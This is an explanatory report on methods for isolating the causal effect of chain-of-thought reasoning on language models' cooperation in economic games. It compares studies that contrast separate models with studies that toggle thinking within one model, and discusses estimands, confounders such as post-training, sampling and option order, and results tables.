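# Isolating the causal effect of reasoning on cooperation in language models

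## What does it mean to say that reasoning changes cooperation?

Reasoning models are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. Researchers have found that these models cooperate less in economic games than ordinary language models do, but disagree about whether the reasoning is the cause.

The claim that reasoning changes cooperation comes mainly from *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) and *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025). But *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models do not cooperate in one-off games whether reasoning is on or off. The disagreement is partly about data and partly about what the claim means. "Reasoning" can refer to three things, each of which needs a different experiment: the text a model writes before it chooses, the training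 that taught it to write such text, or, loosely, whatever separates one released model from another.

### The two games

Most of the evidence comes from two social dilemma games, in which a player who cooperates gives something up and the group gains more than the player loses.

The prisoner's dilemma is named after a story about two accomplices in separate cells. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor offers both prisoners the same deal. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole, and if neither does, both get token sentences. Each prisoner does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would prefer mutual silence to mutual confession. In the general form, confessing is defecting and staying silent is cooperating. A lone defector gets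 T (temptation), two cooperators each get R (reward), two defectors each get P (punishment) and a lone cooperator gets S (sucker), with T > R > P > S.

Li and Shirado had language models play a prisoner's dilemma with points. Two players start with 100 points each, and each either keeps the points or gives them all to the partner, who receives double. If both give, both end with 200. If both keep, both stay at 100. If only one gives, the giver ends with 0 and the other player with 300. Tewolde and colleagues used the same payoffs divided by 100.

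The public goods game extends the problem to a group. In Li and Shirado's version, four players each start with 100 points and decide, without seeing the others' choices, whether to put all 100 into a common project or keep them. The experimenter doubles the contributions and splits them evenly among all four players, whether or not they contributed. A player ends with 100(1 − c) + 50k points, where c is 1 if the player contributes and 0 otherwise, and k is the total number of contributors.

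| Other players who contribute | Points if the player contributes | Points if the player keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 150 |
| 2 | 150 | 200 |
| 3 | 200 | 250 |

In every row, keeping the points leaves a player with 50 more than contributing them. A contribution of 100 becomes 200 in the pot and returns 50 to each of the four players, so the contributor loses 50 and the other three gain 50 each. Everyone ends with 200 if all four contribute, and with 100 if nobody does. Game theorists call keeping the points the dominant action, because it earns more whatever the others do, and they call choosing it defection or free-riding.

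Keeping the points is dominant only for a player who cares only about its own points. A player who valued another player's point at more than a third of its own would contribute here, and in Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma the threshold is one half. Their prompts never told the models to maximise their own points, and ended with a statement that preferable strategies, trust and future interaction were uncertain. Contributing is therefore not a mistake, and a model that keeps its points has not necessarily reasoned better than one that contributes. The games measure the cooperation rate, which is the share of decisions in which a model takes the action that benefits the group at its own expense.

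Either game can be one-shot, with a single decision, or repeated, with the same partners over many rounds. In a repeated game, partners can respond in later rounds to what a player does now, so even a selfish player can benefit from cooperating.

### How a language model comes to think before it answers

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token from all the text so far, then the software draws one, appends it and repeats. The model's weights are the numbers that determine how it computes these probabilities. Training sets these weights, and they don't change when the model is used.

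The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two broad stages of training. In pre-training, developers train the model on billions or trillions of examples of text and other material, over weeks or months, to produce a base model. In post-training, they prepare the base model for use. They may fine-tune it on example answers, reward outputs that people prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback), or reward correct outputs on problems such as mathematics and code (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). Post-training could affect cooperation without involving any reasoning. Li and Shirado suggest that ordinary models may acquire their generosity from human feedback, though they did not test this.

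A thinking trace is the text a model generates while working towards its answer, before giving it. The trace can change the answer because each token the model generates depends on all the text before it, including the trace. For example, if a model in the public goods game writes that contributing leaves it 50 points worse off whatever the others do, it then computes the probabilities of the two options from text that includes that sentence. The trace doesn't change the model's weights or the original question.

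An ordinary model will often write out its reasoning if the prompt contains a phrase like "Let's think step by step", which is called prompted chain-of-thought. Reasoning training changes the model's weights so that it does this without such a prompt. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report by the Chinese company DeepSeek on its reasoning model of that name, describes one method. The developers started from a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and had it make 16 attempts at each of a set of problems with checkable answers. Each attempt could earn one reward for a correct final answer, checked by a rule or a set of test cases, and a second, equally weighted reward for putting its reasoning between the required markers. An attempt's score was its total reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, and the formatting reward is the same for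 all, a correct attempt scores about +1.73 and a wrong one about −0.58. The training algorithm then adjusted the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

The correctness reward depends only on the final answer, and the developers did not constrain the content of the reasoning. Traces still grew during training, to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, while accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The reward does not involve other players or shared pots, so if it changes behaviour in a public goods game, it does so as a side effect.

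Those figures are for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental version. For the released R1, the developers added several training stages, including fine-tuning on non-reasoning data and a second round of reinforcement learning with rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. These stages could also change how generous a model is.

The ordinary model in a comparison can also have had some of the same training as the reasoning model. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) describes how Olmo 3 was trained, an openly documented family with an ordinary version (Instruct) and a reasoning version (Think). Both versions start from a shared base already fine-tuned on examples of thinking, and both later go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They differ in the rest of their training, so the difference in reasoning training between an ordinary model and a reasoning model is sometimes one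 of degree.

### Potential outcomes

A causal claim compares what happened with what would have happened under another action. *Causal Inference* (2024), a textbook by Miguel Hernán and James Robins, opens with a patient called Zeus, who receives a heart transplant and dies five days later. If Zeus would have lived without the transplant, the transplant caused his death. The book calls the two results, one with the transplant and one without, Zeus's potential outcomes. Nobody can observe both, so medical researchers usually rely on averages over groups of patients.

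With a language model the position is better. A researcher can give the same weights the same prompt twice, once with thinking and once without. A single run is still a random draw, so the natural thing to compare is a probability. *A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces* (2025) takes this approach to prompts: with the weights frozen, the effect of a prompt is the change it makes to the probability of some property of the output. For cooperation, let

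**Y(w, t, p)** = the probability that a model with weights *w*, under thinking condition *t*, cooperates when given prompt *p*.

Li and Shirado estimated such quantities by running each model 100 times on each game and recording how often it cooperated. The notation is clear only if its parts are clearly defined, and in practice the definitions of all three things a researcher sets (the thinking condition, the prompt and the partners) can be vague.

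A model may still reason when *t* is "off". *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) compared asking a model for only the answer to a test question with forcing a direct answer, which the researchers did by writing the opening of the answer themselves and stopping the model at most 16 tokens later. Even when told never to show any working, 29 models with downloadable weights answered at length a third of the time. A commercial flagship with its reasoning mode off wrote long answers to 76% of the questions on two mathematics benchmarks, and all 80 of the long answers that the researchers sampled contained a reasoning step. On one of those benchmarks, chain-of-thought raised the flagship's score by 2.7 percentage points over the requested answers and by 16.0 points over the forced ones.

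These results come from mathematics, and models may be less inclined to write out their working when deciding whether to share 100 points. But the same gap in the definition exists in cooperation studies. Li and Shirado let models reply in free text when they compared released models, so a model with thinking off could still reason in its visible answer. To force an answer, a cooperation study could begin the reply with "I choose Option" and let the model supply the letter. Ariel and colleagues note that the current flagship models of three leading developers do not accept requests with reasoning switched off, so studies of those models can no longer use that setting as a baseline.

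The effect of changing the prompt *p* is also ambiguous. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compared to What?* that any edit to a prompt changes its wording along with whatever the researcher meant to change. DeepSeek-R1 switched its answers to medical exam questions 14.9% of the time when they altered the patient's gender, and 14.1% of the time when they only paraphrased a sentence. An instruction to reason step by step is also an edit, so some of its effect on cooperation could come from the added words rather than the reasoning. Yang and colleagues recommend measuring the effect of a harmless rewording alongside that of the intended edit.

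In a one-shot game, a model decides before it learns anything about what the others do, so their settings cannot affect its choice. In a repeated game, each new prompt reports the previous round, so the model's later choices depend partly on whether its partners were thinking. The textbook term for this is interference, as when one patient's outcome depends on another's treatment. The effect of thinking on cooperation in a repeated game therefore has no single value until the researcher specifies who the partners are and how they are set up.

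### Four estimands

An estimand is the exact quantity a study sets out to measure. Lundberg, Johnson and Stewart (2021), in *What Is Your Estimand?*, argue that researchers should state it precisely, without reference to any statistical model. At least four estimands could define the effect of reasoning on cooperation. In the table, w₀ and w₁ are the weights of an ordinary model and a reasoning model that share a base model, and A and B are any two released models, run in the modes people use.

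| Estimand | Contrast | Design |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking effect | Y(w, on, p) − Y(w, off, p) | Thinking toggle in one model; prompted chain-of-thought in an ordinary model |
| Dose effect | Y(w, more, p) − Y(w, less, p) | Reasoning budget in one model |
| Training effect | Y(w₁, t, p) − Y(w₀, t, p) | Paired models, with thinking held the same |
| Swap effect | Y(w_B, t_B, p) − Y(w_A, t_A, p) | Naive comparison of two released models |

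The thinking, training and swap effects can differ widely. Suppose an ordinary model cooperates in 90% of runs when it answers directly and in 70% when it thinks first. A reasoning model from the same base cooperates in 60% of runs with thinking off and in 20% with thinking on. The thinking effect is then −20 percentage points in the ordinary model and −40 in the reasoning model. The training effect is −30 points with thinking off and −50 with it on. The swap effect of replacing the ordinary model, answering directly, with the reasoning model, thinking, is −70 points. A claim that reasoning reduces cooperation could refer to any of these five numbers.

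The cleanest way to estimate the thinking effect is a thinking toggle, a setting that turns the trace on or off while the weights stay the same. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) uses this design outside economics and calls it a single-checkpoint comparison, a checkpoint being one saved set of weights. The paper warns that "on" produces different amounts of thinking in different companies' models, so a larger effect in one family may only reflect a longer trace. However carefully it is run, the toggle also cannot measure the training effect. A reasoning model's weights have been through reasoning training in both conditions, so whatever that training did to behaviour with thinking off cancels out of the comparison. Training could therefore have changed cooperation even if the toggle makes no difference.

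Prompted chain-of-thought also estimates an effect of thinking, but for a model that may never have had reasoning training. It changes the prompt *p* in order to change the thinking *t*, so it runs into the paraphrase problem, since the new wording may itself affect cooperation.

To measure the dose effect, the researcher varies the reasoning budget, set either as a cap on tokens or as an effort level such as low, medium or high. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), a study of how reasoning models interpret the words "some" and "or", bases its conclusions about the amount of thinking on token caps, because effort levels and on/off switches can also change the hidden instructions around the prompt. However, caps cut thoughts off in the middle, so the study also sorts uncapped answers by how long the model happened to think. This avoids the truncation, but the researcher no longer assigns the lengths,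 so longer runs may differ from shorter ones in other ways.

The training effect is the hardest to isolate, because reasoning training may change what a model does even when it writes no trace, and it also changes what the model writes when it does think. In *Thinking Leakage*, Liu and Honavar (2026) address this problem in mathematics by treating accuracy as a function of the weights and of how far the model engages in thinking. They took hybrid models, which offer a thinking and a non-thinking mode on one set of weights, and trained them further in the non-thinking mode alone. The models' internal activity in that mode became more like that of the thinking mode, and between 42% and 79% of the gain in accuracy depended on this shift. Keeping *t* at "off" before and after training may therefore fail to hold thinking constant. Setting *t* to "on" for two paired models has a similar problem,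 because the shared setting does not make them write the same trace.

Measuring the swap effect requires no shared base and no assumption about training. A company deciding which of two models should negotiate on its behalf may need only this effect, which a naive comparison measures. Reading the result as a thinking effect or a training effect is a problem because differences other than reasoning, such as pre-training data, human feedback or release date, could also change cooperation. These differences are part of the swap effect by definition, but they are confounders for the other estimands. Li and Shirado's comparisons between separately released models rely on the assumption, which they state openly, that models within each developer's family share foundations in training data and algorithms. They base this assumption on the models' close release dates.

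## Why is comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one not enough?

Both studies behind the claim that reasoning reduces cooperation rely mainly on comparing reasoning models with ordinary ones. They found large gaps, but the models they compared also differed in training, age and sometimes developer. Other studies have found that such differences can change cooperation by tens of percentage points.

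### Two models from the same developer

Li and Shirado tested five pairs of models, with both models in a pair coming from the same developer. The OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek pairs each consist of two separately released models. Each of the other two pairs is a single model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Qwen3-30B, with thinking off and on.

Every model played six games, 100 times each. Besides the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, there was a dictator game, in which the model decides how many of its 100 points to give to a partner who has none. The remaining three games measure punishment:

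- In the ultimatum game, the model states the smallest part of a partner's 100 points that it would accept. Refusing an offer leaves both players with nothing.
- In second-party punishment, the model learns that it gave 50 points to a partner who gave nothing. It can pay 6 points to take 30 away from that partner.
- In third-party punishment, the model sees one player take points from another. It can pay 6 points to take 30 from the taker.

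The published results for the OpenAI and Google pairs were as follows.

| Measure | GPT-4o | o1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperated, of 100 | 95 | 16 | 96 | 3 |
| Public goods: contributed, of 100 | 96 | 20 | 100 | 2 |
| Dictator: mean share given | 49.6% | 42.0% | 47.3% | 29.7% |
| Ultimatum: mean lowest acceptable share | 10.0% | 6.8% | 9.2% | 7.6% |
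| Second-party: punished, of 100 | 13 | 4 | 100 | 74 |
| Third-party: punished, of 100 | 98 | 59 | 100 | 81 |

With 100 runs per model, the standard error of a difference between two rates is at most about 7 percentage points. The gaps in the prisoner's dilemma and public goods game are 76 to 98 points, too large to be due to chance.

o1's results in the dictator game fit poorly with Li and Shirado's description of the reasoning models as favouring individual rationality. A player who cared only about its own points would give nothing, and o1 did so in just 16 of 100 trials. Its mean gift was 42.0 points, with a standard deviation of 18.3, which would result from giving exactly half in the other 84. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same model kept its points in 84 of 100 trials.

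Li and Shirado also had groups of four play ten rounds of the public goods game. Each contribution adds 100 points to the group's total, so full cooperation would gain a group 4,000 points. Groups of only GPT-4o gained 3,932 on average, and groups of only o1 gained 740. Replacing some GPT-4o players with o1 also changed how the remaining GPT-4o players behaved. Their cooperation fell over the rounds, and it fell faster when there were more o1 players.

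Li and Shirado attribute these gaps to reasoning on the assumption that the models "share similar base training data and architectural foundations". They accept that the models may differ in other ways, but treat reasoning as the key difference. Even if the assumption is right, it covers only what the models had in common before post-training. OpenAI could have changed its human feedback, fine-tuning examples or safety training between releasing GPT-4o in May 2024 and o1 in December.

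They also make two different claims. They describe the comparison as probing the association between reasoning and cooperation in deployed models, but in the abstract they write that reasoning models "consistently reduce cooperation". The data directly support the first claim, but support the second only if we assume that the compared models share foundations and that nothing else in post-training affects cooperation.

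### Seven agents choosing their own rules

*Corrupted by Reasoning* uses a longer and more complicated game, in which seven agents, all running the same model, play 15 rounds. At the start of each round, every agent joins one of two groups, called institutions, and receives 20 tokens to keep or contribute. The software multiplies each institution's contributions by 1.6 and splits them evenly among its members. If all seven agents are in one institution, an agent gets back about 0.23 tokens for each token it contributes.

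In the sanctioning institution, members then receive another 20 tokens, which they can keep or spend on each other. One token buys either a reward that adds one token to another member's payoff or a punishment that removes three. The sanction-free institution has no such stage. Agents see their own last five rounds and anonymous records of what everyone else did. The researchers classed an agent as a free rider in any round where it contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

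| Model | Type | Mean contribution (of 20) | Free-riding decisions | Chose sanctioning institution | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Ordinary | 18.71 | 0% | 99.6% | 5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Ordinary | 14.88 | 0% | 58.9% | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Ordinary | 14.34 | 0% | 98.5% | 5 |
| GPT-4o | Ordinary | 13.71 | 0% | 97.5% | 5 |
| o1-preview | Reasoning | 9.24 | 51.4% | 47.6% | 1 |
| o1-mini | Reasoning | 5.39 | 69.3% | 28.0% | 5 |

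The researchers also ran a third reasoning model, o3-mini, at three effort levels. Its contributions fell between those of o1-preview and those of the ordinary models.

The 105 contribution decisions in a run are not independent, because the seven agents watch and respond to each other for 15 rounds, so the effective sample is smaller than 105. For o1-preview, which cost $55 a run, there is only one group. It contributed at least 15 tokens in 44% of decisions and at most 5 in 51%, and the researchers class its behaviour as unstable. A second group could easily have had a different average.

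Letting agents choose their institution makes their contributions harder to interpret. o1-mini's agents mostly chose the sanction-free institution, where they couldn't be punished for keeping their tokens. Their low contributions therefore reflect both their preference for that institution and their response to its incentives. The preference doesn't determine the response, since GPT-4o-mini's agents avoided the sanctioning institution in 41% of decisions and still never free-rode.

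All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, while the ordinary models came from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. The fairest comparison is therefore within OpenAI, where the two ordinary models contributed about 14 tokens, o1-mini contributed 5 and o1-preview contributed 9. The researchers' robustness checks instead compared only Meta's Llama-3.3-70B with o1-mini, changing the multiplier, the endowment, and the cost and strength of punishment, with one run per change. Llama contributed between 86% and 95% of its tokens throughout, and o1-mini between 7% and 50%. The gap persisted when the game changed, but it could still come from other differences between the models, which were made by different companies and share no base model.

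The ordinary models in this study also reasoned before they chose. The prompt asked every agent to reply in a structured format, giving its reasoning and then its decision. When agents chose an institution, it also told them to "reason deeply about the best strategy". By the definitions used here, that is prompted chain-of-thought. Llama gave away 94% of its tokens while writing out reasons each time. The study therefore compares a short written justification with a long trained thinking trace followed by a short justification. It doesn't show what happens when a model goes from no reasoning to some.

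One robustness check happens to come close to testing whether writing reasons first lowers contributions. The researchers rewrote the instructions as a story about a community project and put the decision field before the reasoning field. Llama's average contribution was 18.79 tokens, against 18.71 originally. If writing reasons first had been lowering contributions, they should have risen, but they had little room to rise, and this was again a single run. The agents could also still see the reasons they had given in earlier rounds.

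### What else differs between the models

A reasoning model and an ordinary one could differ in how much they cooperate even if reasoning had no effect, because they may also differ in base model, the rest of post-training, size, release date, sampling settings, token limits or output format.

**Base model.** Models may already lean towards cooperation after pre-training. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, found that when Llama-3-8B plays a prisoner's dilemma, its later layers shift strongly towards cooperating before the final layer partly reverses the shift. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026), a paper on using language models to simulate people, reports that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also found this tendency in the base model, where it was stronger than after instruction tuning. This evidence comes from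 one model and one game, but it conflicts with Li and Shirado's suggestion that generosity comes from human feedback. If the tendency comes from pre-training, two models with different bases could differ in how much they cooperate before any post-training.

The best evidence on post-training comes from *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven families of small open models at three stages: the base model, the model after fine-tuning on example answers, and the model after further training on preferences or rewards. At every stage, the models wrote a rationale before choosing. Copies of each model played each other for 200 rounds and could see up to the last 40. The table shows cooperation rates averaged across the seven families, as a range over four payoff settings. The prisoner's dilemma here has three players, each of which can give up some of its own payoff to benefit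 the other two.

| Game | Base | After fine-tuning on examples | After preference or reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 57–60% | 34–43% | 31–42% |
| Three-player prisoner's dilemma | 53–54% | 13–16% | 9–12% |

Post-training lowered cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma by around 40 percentage points, and most of the drop came from fine-tuning on examples. Some of the base models' cooperation may have been almost random choice, since their rates were near 50% and barely changed with the payoffs. But comparing two models with different post-training would measure the whole difference in cooperation, whatever its source.

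Part of the gap in cooperation between o1-mini and a 70-billion-parameter Llama could come from a difference in size rather than from reasoning. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos asked for only an action, Llama-3-8B defected in almost every round of a 50-round prisoner's dilemma against itself, while Llama-3-70B and two Qwen models with 32 and 72 billion parameters cooperated in every round. The researchers call the link with size suggestive, because they tested only one small model and the large models' perfect cooperation depended on the options being named Cooperate and Defect. Larger models also don't always cooperate more. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, GPT-4o-mini contributed slightly more than GPT-4o.

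If a reasoning model and an ordinary one were released at different times, they may also differ in training data and methods, because developers revise these between releases. The newer model may have been trained on more of the research literature about the games, including papers about language models playing them. Li and Shirado did not tell models that their public goods game would repeat, because they were concerned that the models might have learned from this literature that cooperation is beneficial in the repeated game.

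**Sampling settings.** Temperature controls how random a model's choice of tokens is. At temperature 1 the software uses the model's probabilities as they are, and lower values favour the more likely options. If a model that answers directly has an 80% chance of cooperating at temperature 1, its chance at 0.7 is 0.8^(1/0.7) ÷ (0.8^(1/0.7) + 0.2^(1/0.7)), or about 88%, and it approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero. *Corrupted by Reasoning* set the temperature to 1.0 for ordinary models and left it unset for reasoning models, while Li and Shirado used each provider's defaults.

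When a model chooses directly between two options, changing the temperature cannot move an option's probability from above one half to below it, so temperature alone could not lower a model's cooperation rate from 95% to 16%. This limit does not hold when the model first writes a long thinking trace, because the temperature also affects which arguments it writes down.

A reasoning model can hit its token limit before it reaches an answer. If the lost runs would have cooperated more or less often than the rest, the recorded cooperation rate will be wrong. Suppose a model would cooperate in 40 of 100 runs, but half of the 60 defecting runs hit the limit and are dropped. The recorded rate is then 40 out of 70, or 57%, instead of 40%. Researchers usually give reasoning models a higher limit for this reason, but the limit then becomes another difference between the two models.

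The requested output format can determine whether an ordinary model reasons, as the reasoning field in *Corrupted by Reasoning* did. In Li and Shirado's free-text comparison, GPT-4o took 1.85 seconds on average and o1 took 25.89, so GPT-4o probably gave mostly short answers. Li and Shirado also used GPT-4o to identify the chosen option when a reply contained more than the option's name. Any errors it made would mainly affect the models that wrote longer replies.

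The order of the options may have mattered more. In Li and Shirado's prompts, cooperating was always Option A, and so was punishing. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose Option A in 96, 100, 100 and 100 of its 100 runs of each of the four two-option games. A model that cooperates and punishes cheaters would produce these numbers, but so would one that simply picks the first option. If the second explanation is right, thinking may have caused the fall from 96 to 3 by removing a habit of answering A, without making the model less generous. A fixed preference for the first option can't explain GPT-4o's 95 and 96, because GPT-4o chose Option A only 13 times in second-party punishment. Li and Shirado recommend randomising the order in future work.

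### Differences between developers and generations

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, gives an idea of how large the differences between released models can be. Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Ten were cooperation games, including versions of the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the models were told this in the prompt. Affonso labelled the options with neutral letters and randomised both the letters and their order.

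Average cooperation ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. These averages are not quite comparable, because the cheaper models played each other as well as fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, while the most expensive ones played only fixed strategies. Some models' cooperation depends heavily on what their partner does. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, cooperated 93% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its partner had defected. But the gap between the two models was even wider in the first round, before any partner had acted, when Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 100% of the time and GPT-5 Nano 2.4%.

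Affonso concludes that the developer predicts cooperation better than size, reasoning capability or generation does. Affonso supports this ranking only with averages and ranges for each developer, saying that formal tests on so few models would have too little power. In a rough check using the 25 published averages, the developer accounts for about 40% of the variance between models, while randomly assigned labels with the same group sizes would account for 25% on average. The developer therefore probably matters, but the averages for OpenAI's models alone ranged from 1.5% to 53.7%.

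Within developers, cooperation changed from one generation to the next, and not in a consistent direction.

| Developer | Earlier model | Middle model | Later model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o Mini: 50.3% | GPT-4.1 Mini: 38.5% | GPT-5 Mini: 6.3% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 8.3% | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 28.5% | Gemini 3 Flash: 56.8% |

Neither trend is smooth. Cooperation rose back to 48.4% with OpenAI's later GPT-5.4, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated less (35.7%) than Gemini 3 Pro (56.2%). Size and generation are also hard to separate. Affonso traces OpenAI's decline from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Nano, but GPT-4.1 Nano cooperated 23 points less than GPT-4.1 Mini, from the same generation.

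Reasoning could partly explain these trends. Affonso lists GPT-5 Mini, GPT-5 Nano and Google's Gemini 3 Pro as non-thinking models, although OpenAI and Google released them as reasoning models. The safest figure for a change without reasoning is therefore the 12-point fall from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-4.1 Mini. If reasoning drove both trends, it would have to lower cooperation in OpenAI's models and raise it in Google's.

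An ordinary model's cooperation rate also depends heavily on the experiment. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in 96 and 100 of 100 runs for Li and Shirado, but in 8.3% of decisions for Affonso. Even in the first round of Affonso's games, its rate was only 12.8%. Those games differ in many ways, but we would expect a lower rate under their randomised option order if the earlier figures came partly from a preference for Option A. Llama-3.3-70B also varied widely. It contributed 94% of its tokens in *Corrupted by Reasoning*. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), a study of how models respond to longer game histories, it cooperated in every prisoner's dilemma decision reported for it without reasoning. In Affonso's cooperation games it averaged 19.9%. A reasoning model therefore has little room to cooperate more than Llama in the first two settings, or less than Gemini 2.0 Flash in Affonso's.

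### Does agreement across families rescue the comparison?

Li and Shirado's best defence is that the result has the same direction in all five model families, which come from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Anthropic and Alibaba. In each family, the reasoning version cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game and the dictator game, so all 15 comparisons agree. If confounders pushed each family's cooperation up or down at random, the chance of all five going down would be 1 in 32, so unrelated changes at the five companies are an unlikely explanation.

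This is a good argument against accidents that affect one family, but a weaker one against a confounder that affects every family in the same direction. Post-training could be such a confounder, because separately released reasoning models have usually had more of it or a different kind. Liu and colleagues found that post-training generally lowers cooperation, so it would push in the observed direction. But in their five games where all players have the same two options and payoffs, the last stage of training lowered average cooperation by less than 9 points at every payoff setting they report, far less than the 76 to 98 points in the OpenAI and Google pairs. Their models had at most 8 billion parameters and played repeated games, so the comparison is loose, but extra post-training of the ordinary kind does not look like enough to explain gaps of that size.

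The agreement is also weaker outside Li and Shirado's cooperation games. Their punishment results went in different directions in different model families, and in Affonso's games DeepSeek-R1 cooperated slightly more than DeepSeek-V3. *Corrupted by Reasoning* adds little evidence of agreement across families, because its reasoning models all come from OpenAI, which Li and Shirado had already covered.

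Even if reasoning were the cause, the agreement could mean either that reasoning makes models less generous in general or that it moves them towards whatever the stated payoffs reward. *Same Method, Different Task* predicts the second, which would mean less cooperation in games that reward defection and more in games that reward cooperation. It calls the evidence on reasoning models mixed and cites a study of indirect reciprocity, where helping one player earns a reputation that can lead others to help in return. Reasoning models followed the incentives more closely in that study than chat models did. All three of Li and Shirado's cooperation games reward keeping one's points, so their results can't distinguish the two explanations. The o1 dictator results count somewhat against both, since o1 usually gave away half its points in a game that rewards giving nothing.

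The five families also do not provide equally strong evidence. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-30B, the ordinary and reasoning versions are the same model with a setting changed, so the base model, size and release date cannot explain the difference. In the prisoner's dilemma, turning thinking on lowered cooperation in both models, but by 4 points in Claude and 100 points in Qwen.

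## What happens when thinking is switched on and off in the same model?

Turning thinking on had very different effects on cooperation in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-30B. In studies of newer models, it has made almost no difference.

Researchers still often compare separate models instead of switching thinking on and off in the same one. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), a study of the prisoner's dilemma, compares an older generation of models without extended thinking with a newer one that has it. It acknowledges that the generations also differ in training data, human feedback, scale and safety tuning.

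### How a thinking toggle works

In a hybrid model, a setting in the user's request turns thinking on or off. In Qwen3, an open model family from Alibaba, this setting changes the text that the model continues. With thinking on, the reply opens with a marker for the start of thinking, followed by the reasoning trace, a closing marker and the answer. With thinking off, the software inserts both markers with nothing between them, and the model continues with its answer. The developers trained the model on examples of both kinds, so an empty thinking block usually leads to a direct answer.

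Users of commercial models turn thinking on or off through the developer's interface. Li and Shirado turned on "extended thinking" in Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a budget of 6,144 tokens, within a limit of 8,192 for the whole reply. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash also takes a token budget, and setting it to zero turns thinking off.

Newer models often let users adjust the amount of thinking instead of turning it on or off. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), a study of models that discuss questions in groups, used a small amount of thinking in three models, which required a different setting for each. It gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a budget of 1,024 tokens, set GPT-5-nano's reasoning effort to "low", and set Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's thinking level to "low". The lowest setting does not always turn thinking off. Gemini 3 Flash's lowest level, "minimal", usually produces no thinking, but Google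 does not guarantee this. As Ariel and colleagues noted, some flagship models cannot run without thinking, so studies that switch thinking on and off have to use older or smaller models.

### What the toggle leaves uncontrolled

The toggle holds the weights fixed, but it does not guarantee that the two modes differ only in whether the model writes a trace.

Developers can train the two modes on different examples. Suppose a developer rewards warm, generous replies mainly in the direct mode and correct solutions to mathematics problems mainly in the thinking mode. The markers that select a mode could then also make the model's answers more or less generous, whatever the reasoning trace contains. Comparing the two modes would still correctly measure the effect of switching between them, but part of that effect would come from how the developer trained each mode.

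The sampling settings may also change with the mode. Anthropic does not let users adjust the temperature while extended thinking is on, and Qwen's developers recommend a temperature of 0.6 with thinking and 0.7 without. Affonso kept the temperature at 1.0 throughout, but allowed replies of up to 16,384 tokens with thinking and only 4,096 without. The different limits probably mattered little, because fewer than 1% of replies lacked a readable choice.

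A more serious problem is that models can still reason in the visible answer when thinking is off. Affonso collected 545,691 visible replies of at least 30 characters, about two for every three decisions, so many models wrote more than the letter of their choice. In one published example, Claude Opus 4.6, run without thinking, gives a reason for cooperating before naming its option. Li and Shirado also accepted free text. Comparing thinking with such replies will probably understate the effect of going from no reasoning to some.

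Tewolde and colleagues prevented this by telling the model without reasoning to give only its output and no explanation. But they told the model with reasoning to think step by step and explain itself, so they changed the prompt along with the toggle. Either change could have caused a difference between the two conditions.

### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-30B

Li and Shirado gave each model identical prompts in both modes.

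| Measure | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, off | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on | Qwen3-30B, off | Qwen3-30B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperated, of 100 | 100 | 96 | 100 | 0 |
| Public goods: contributed, of 100 | 99 | 93 | 64 | 0 |
| Dictator: mean share given | 41.0% | 32.1% | 50.0% | 9.9% |
| Ultimatum: mean lowest acceptable share | 20.1% | 22.1% | 27.5% | 21.2% |
| Second-party: punished, of 100 | 92 | 74 | 96 | 57 |
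| Third-party: punished, of 100 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 59 |

The evidence that thinking lowered Claude's cooperation is weak in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game. Li and Shirado report both drops as significant at the 5% level, but their test relies on an approximation that is poor when almost every run has the same result. Fisher's exact test, which avoids the approximation, gives p-values of 0.12 and 0.06.

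The fall in the dictator game is much clearer. Claude gave 8.9 fewer points with thinking on, a difference of about eight standard errors. The dictator game can reveal a small change in generosity because the model may give any number of points. In the other two games it must give everything or nothing, so a slightly less generous model may still make the same choice every time.

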